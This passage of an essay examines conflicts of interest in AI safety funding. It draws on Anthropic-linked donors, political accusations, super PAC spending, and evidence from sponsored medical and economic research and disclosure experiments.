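More funders would help only if they have different investments. Coefficient Giving, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic all have a link to Anthropic's first funding round, so an evaluator supported by all four would be less independent than it appears. Adding the OpenAI Foundation, which has an interest in a rival, might balance the others or might just give the evaluator two companies to avoid offending. Astralis Foundation, which refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, is a more independent source. So are governments,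 although they have their own reasons to favour domestic companies.

The promised windfall could make the problem worse, because many of the new donors will be Anthropic's founders and staff. The founders will keep control of the company while they give their shares away. A special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a founder who keeps 2% of their original holding still helps decide how to cast them. If the founders fund evaluations of Claude, the evaluators will be taking money from the people who run the company. Many employees may give anonymously through donor-advised funds, so an evaluator that accepts such gifts should disclose whether any come from people at the companies it evaluates.

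### The political version of the charge

Critics in Washington have made a cruder version of the argument. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the network of AI safety donors and recipients a "doomer industrial complex". On this view, rich effective altruists pay researchers, journalists and campaigners to frighten the public, and the resulting regulation protects leading companies such as Anthropic from competition. Bass makes the same case in more detail and wants Congress to investigate. Others have attacked the movement's ethics. After Anthropic announced its fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Olson reports that the Trump White House has also highlighted effective altruists' concern for animals and for people who do not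 yet exist.

Records of grants and investments support part of this. A few donors supply most of the money for AI safety, some of them invested in Anthropic, and people move between the funders, the recipients and the company. None of this shows that the fear is insincere or that Anthropic directs the campaign. MIRI's staff were warning about AI two decades before Anthropic existed, and many of the people the network supports want governments to stop the company's main line of work.

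Bass's version is also hard to disprove. It treats a recipient's approval of Anthropic's models as evidence that the company has captured the recipient, and it treats warnings about AI as serving the company too, because they make its products sound powerful and bring regulation closer. This reasoning doesn't distinguish an honest evaluator from a corrupt one. To make the accusation useful, Bass would need to name a finding that METR or Redwood changed, delayed or left out.

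Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer politicians towards speculative dangers and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also suspected that licensing rules, which some people in the network favoured, would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what positions to take.

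That reply addresses only the instructions fellows receive, and a programme can choose people who already worry about existential risk and then give them no instructions. The reports established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not show that any office wrote a different bill because of a fellow. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical experts, so a fellow who understands AI may have a lot of influence whatever their opinions. The offices would probably have struggled to hire such people themselves.

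The industry also funded fellows. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for AI specialists in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These donors had a plain commercial interest in the laws that those offices were drafting. Both programmes put privately funded advisers inside the legislature, so an objection on principle to one also applies to the other.

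### What the industry spends

The AI industry's money is easiest to see in elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence American elections. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, and it and its affiliates had just over $20 million left, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Those sums add up to only about half of the initial amount, partly because Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. The industry's promised donations should therefore be discounted in the same way as Anthropic's.

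On the other side, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending, and Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations. Public First gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long worked on AI safety laws. Hashim and Irwin think the safety side is now willing to outspend Leading the Future. Their newsletter, *Transformer*, belongs to the Tarbell Center, one of the groups Bass accuses, so they have a stake in the argument. Their figures, however, come largely from public election filings.

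Safety donors spend more if all kinds of spending are counted. Coefficient Giving alone put $409 million into AI safety in 2025, about four times what Leading the Future had at its launch. Most of the $409 million went to research, training and salaries, which affect politics slowly, if at all, whereas a super PAC spends its money on particular candidates. The industry also pays lobbyists and lawyers whose costs do not appear in a super PAC's accounts, so the two totals are a poor guide to which side has more influence.

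The donors' interests differ as well. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz own parts of AI companies and paid for a campaign that would give those companies more freedom. Moskovitz has mostly paid for work that could lower the value of shares he used to own. Anthropic backs Public First and so supports politicians who want to regulate its own industry. It may sincerely want those laws, and it may also expect them to burden its rivals more. Public First is a much better example than METR for critics who say that Anthropic pays for AI safety advocacy.

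## What studies of donors and sponsored research in other fields show

People who accuse donors of biasing AI safety research mostly rely on records of who funded whom. Medical researchers have gone further and compared the findings of studies with different funders. Their results don't apply directly to existential-risk research, because a drug company has a product to sell, while most donors to existential-risk research have a belief about a danger. But both choose whom to fund, and both would prefer some findings to others.

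### Drug companies and the trials they pay for

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption*, an article on the drug industry's effect on medical science, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' studies would.

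The sponsored studies did as well as other studies on the usual quality checks. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders, because companies might get better results by testing drugs they already expect to work. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a rival, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker funded the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's funding.

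Most of this gap arose because some trials were never published. A company that runs ten honest trials and publishes only the best five will still mislead doctors. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

An AI evaluator could create the same bias by running many tests and publishing only some of them. The parallel is closest when the evaluator's donor owns shares in an AI company. Evaluators could use medicine's remedy by announcing their tests beforehand and publishing every result. Researchers could also copy Oostrom's method if groups with different funders ran the same tests on the same model. The method would be much harder to use in the rest of the field, since few groups working on existential risk try to answer exactly the same factual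 question.

Sponsors with nothing to sell may also get the answers they like. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) found only two studies of this kind in economics. One found that government-funded research reported larger economic benefits from government spending, and the other that researchers with ties to central banks reported larger benefits from the banks' own bond-buying programmes. These sponsors are more like a donor with a belief than a drug company is, although the central-bank researchers were judging their own institutions' policy. The nearest equivalent in this field is a funder or recipient that evaluates its own work, as CFAR did when it counted the alumni it had helped.

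Barrios and colleagues pooled earlier medical reviews and found a much larger sponsorship effect in observational studies than in randomised trials. Researchers have more choices to make when they analyse existing records than when they run a trial to a fixed plan. Forecasts and philosophical arguments about AI involve more judgment than either kind of study, so a funder's preferences could affect them more, even if everyone is sincere.

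### Grants that tolerate failure

Sponsors also affect which projects scientists are willing to try. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private nonprofit, with similar scientists funded by the US government's National Institutes of Health. The institute gives researchers several years of freedom and tolerates early failure. The government grants had short review cycles and deliverables set in advance, and they were hard to renew after a project failed.

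The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and tracked their work until 2006, according to the science blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009). It compared them with two groups, 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 people with a special government award for promising projects. The economists gave more weight to the people in these groups whose earlier records most resembled those of the institute's scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed over time. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved further into new subjects.

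This is good evidence that funding terms matter, but the institute picks people it thinks are exceptional, and it may have noticed promise that publication records didn't show. Its support also differed from a government grant in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer funding.

The finding probably carries over to research on existential risk in one respect. A group that has to show results within a year will avoid projects that might take five. Researchers have little reason to start a slow project when they depend on one-year grants, like MIRI's first from Open Philanthropy, or on awards that vary sharply from round to round, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's.

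But the institute chose biologists with strong records, and other scientists' later use of their work helped to show whether the research it funded had succeeded. MIRI had similar freedom during the ambitious research push it began in 2017, which it said in December 2020 had largely failed. Tolerating that failure was reasonable, but it is harder to know when to stop in a field where even success is difficult to recognise.

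### The Gates Foundation and malaria

A funder that dominates a field can affect who is available to criticise its choices. Arata Kochi, then head of the World Health Organization's (WHO) malaria programme, made this complaint about the Gates Foundation in an internal memo that The New York Times reported in February 2008. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists had become a "cartel" whose linked funding gave each a reason to protect the others' work, and that independent reviewers were becoming harder to find. Kochi also thought the foundation was pressing the WHO to recommend preventive malaria treatment for infants on weak evidence.

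Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review. To its credit, the foundation had also put a great deal of money into a disease that rich countries had neglected.

The World Health Organization recommended the infant treatment in 2010, so the foundation may well have been right about the medicine, but that does not answer Kochi's point about reviewers. However, Kochi had reason to resent the foundation, because his agency was losing influence to it, and one official's memo cannot establish how scientists behaved.

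Kochi's complaint applies to AI safety better than the findings from drug trials do, because it doesn't depend on the funder having anything to sell. Like malaria research, AI safety depends heavily on one funder, and Open Philanthropy struggled to find disinterested experts when it reviewed MIRI. But a mistaken consensus about human extinction could last much longer than one about malaria, because malaria researchers can eventually count infections and deaths, which gives them a fair chance of discovering the mistake.

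### How much readers discount a finding

A sponsor can damage a finding's credibility whether or not it influenced the research. In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of trials of imaginary drugs, randomly varying the quality of the methods and the funding source. NEJM Clinician reports that doctors trusted a trial less, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, if a drug company had paid for the trial.

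A similar experiment in the Netherlands found no such effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent psychiatrists one of four versions of a summary about a fictional antipsychotic. The 206 who were told that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and the 187 who were not told this rated it at 4.76, a difference that could easily be chance. The same psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results, but they did not apply this belief to the summary, even though Oostrom found a large sponsorship effect for several drugs, including antipsychotics. A three-arm trial with general practitioners also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on confidence.

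Barrios and colleagues found the largest drops in trust when they surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of Americans. Respondents first rated how much they believed a finding, then read a disclosure about the author and said how it changed their trust. Conflicts of interest lowered trust in economics papers by about 30% on average, but the effect depended heavily on the type of conflict.

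| Disclosure | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Company supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper | −52% |
| $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| Research grant from an interested company | −34% |
| Political membership and donations | −17% |
| Company supplied the data and waived its right to review | +12% |

The percentages are approximate because people chose from phrases, which the survey's researchers converted to numbers. For example, they counted "somewhat" less trust as 20% less. They also told people to think about conflicts of interest and then asked directly about their effect, whereas the Dutch psychiatrists had to notice the funding for themselves. This probably explains much of the difference. In January 2026 the survey's researchers registered a plan to repeat the test with separate groups of people, which should give a better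 estimate.

Real citations suggest a smaller penalty. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, examined more than 17,000 medical articles. Those with disclosed conflicts had over two and a half times as many citations as those without, apparently because drug companies work with better researchers. To get around this, the study looked at researchers who first disclosed a conflict after journals tightened their rules. Citations to papers they had already published fell by up to 7% compared with citations to similar researchers' papers. Less well-known researchers lost more, which is worrying for a young field with many junior researchers.

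Passing money through another organisation can hide its source for a while. The tobacco company Philip Morris International pledged $1 billion to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. In *The UK public’s trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, researchers showed people the foundation's description of itself without mentioning the tobacco money. People trusted it more than the company but less than an independent cancer charity. When they learned who funded it, they still thought its scientists were competent but trusted their honesty less. AI safety money often passes through advisers, regrantors and donor-advised funds, so a recipient that names only the last organisation in the chain risks a similar loss of trust.

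Adding respectable partners to a company's research project does not necessarily make people see it as fair. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, described a planned study of trans fats to 526 Americans and varied who would carry it out. Including Kellogg's, the food company, lowered ratings of the partnership's fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, raised them by 0.41. The eight combinations rated least fair all included Kellogg's, and some of them also included a university or government agency.

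The public may therefore have little objection to an organisation that wants to prevent harm, even one with strong opinions. But the organisations studied were research partners rather than funders, and people might see a technology billionaire with strong opinions about AI as more like Kellogg's. None of the experiments described here tested such a donor.

Disclosure is useful because critics can use it, even if many ordinary readers ignore it. It doesn't show how large the bias is, and it lowers trust in honest researchers as well as biased ones. Only 2% of the economists in the survey thought their profession disclosed its conflicts appropriately. The last row of the table is the survey's most useful result for donors. A funder that publicly gives up any right to see a report before publication might earn its recipient more trust than a longer disclosure statement would.

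### Power without a vote

These experiments cannot settle whether donors should have so much influence. By some estimates, philanthropy funds at least 20% of scientific research at American institutions. In an NPR report that Michigan Public republished, Rob Reich, whose proposal for donor disclosure came up in connection with Jeffrey Epstein, called philanthropy "a significant form of power in a society" and said it deserves more scrutiny.

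In his 2018 book *Just Giving*, Reich explains why large foundations are hard to reconcile with democracy. A company that makes bad products loses customers, and a politician who makes bad decisions may lose an election, but a foundation can make bad grants for decades and keep following a donor's wishes long after the donor's death. Taxpayers also share the cost. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given, a gift of $100 costs the donor $65 and the public $35, but the donor alone chooses where the $100 goes.

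Reich nevertheless thinks foundations can play a legitimate role. They can support things most voters do not want, which makes public life more varied. They can also pay for experiments that take too long for politicians and earn too little for companies. If an experiment works, the public can decide whether to adopt it.

The second of these arguments suits existential risk well. Donors paid for AI safety research years before governments did, and Britain's Alignment Project is an example of a government taking up work that donors started. But the argument depends on the public being able to see whether an experiment has worked, and in this field it often can't. The argument from variety is even weaker when one couple supplies most of the money.

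Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, focuses more on the relationship between givers and receivers. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that even a gift that does good can put people in a subordinate position. Donors may substitute their own judgment for that of the people they want to help, or gain authority over matters that others should decide together. She therefore wants donors to have less continuing control over what they give.

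The chilling effect that Moskovitz acknowledged after Good Ventures' exits is a fair example of what worries her, since he had not ordered anyone to avoid a subject. Yet Buterin gave up almost all control over his gift to the Future of Life Institute, and the result was hardly more democratic, because the power passed from one donor to a small board that also did not have to answer to the public.

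Researchers can at least look for another funder or job. Existential-risk work is supposed to protect everyone alive and everyone who might live later, but almost none of them have any say in it. "Democratising Risk" makes a similar complaint, and taking power away from donors would not be enough to answer it.

### A study of AI safety as a community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues applied some of these concerns to AI safety in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The researchers asked how the field's social life, institutions and ideas support one another, and examined four places where those habits form: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

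The study concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one community with shared values and methods. A student might join a reading group, choose a career on the community's advice, and then write research that other members discuss on its forums. The people who recruit the student also help decide which problems are important and whose research is good. Money makes this easier to sustain, and the study emphasises the FTX Future Fund, whose grants in 2022 strengthened many of the community's organisations and helped its ideas reach the mainstream.

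The description of the community is convincing, and people sympathetic to AI safety have noticed the same thing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths along with its faults. CFAR's mix of teaching and recruitment also fits the description.

The study is less convincing about how much the money mattered. The Future Fund lasted less than a year, and Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community was "still going strong" after the fund disappeared. The launch of ChatGPT would also have drawn attention to the dangers of AI regardless of who was making grants.

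The study's method can't separate these causes. Ahmed and her co-authors give a qualitative account of four places they chose, and they deliberately leave out parallel groups, such as researchers who work on the harms AI already causes. Those groups have their own donors, forums and shared convictions. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusually closed or similar to other young fields with a strong sense of purpose.

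Beliefs that people hold as part of a shared culture can still be true. Malaria researchers who depended on the Gates Foundation, for example, were right that mosquitoes spread malaria. The study gives outsiders a reason to check the community's claims for themselves, and not to treat agreement among people with the same training and funders as independent confirmation.
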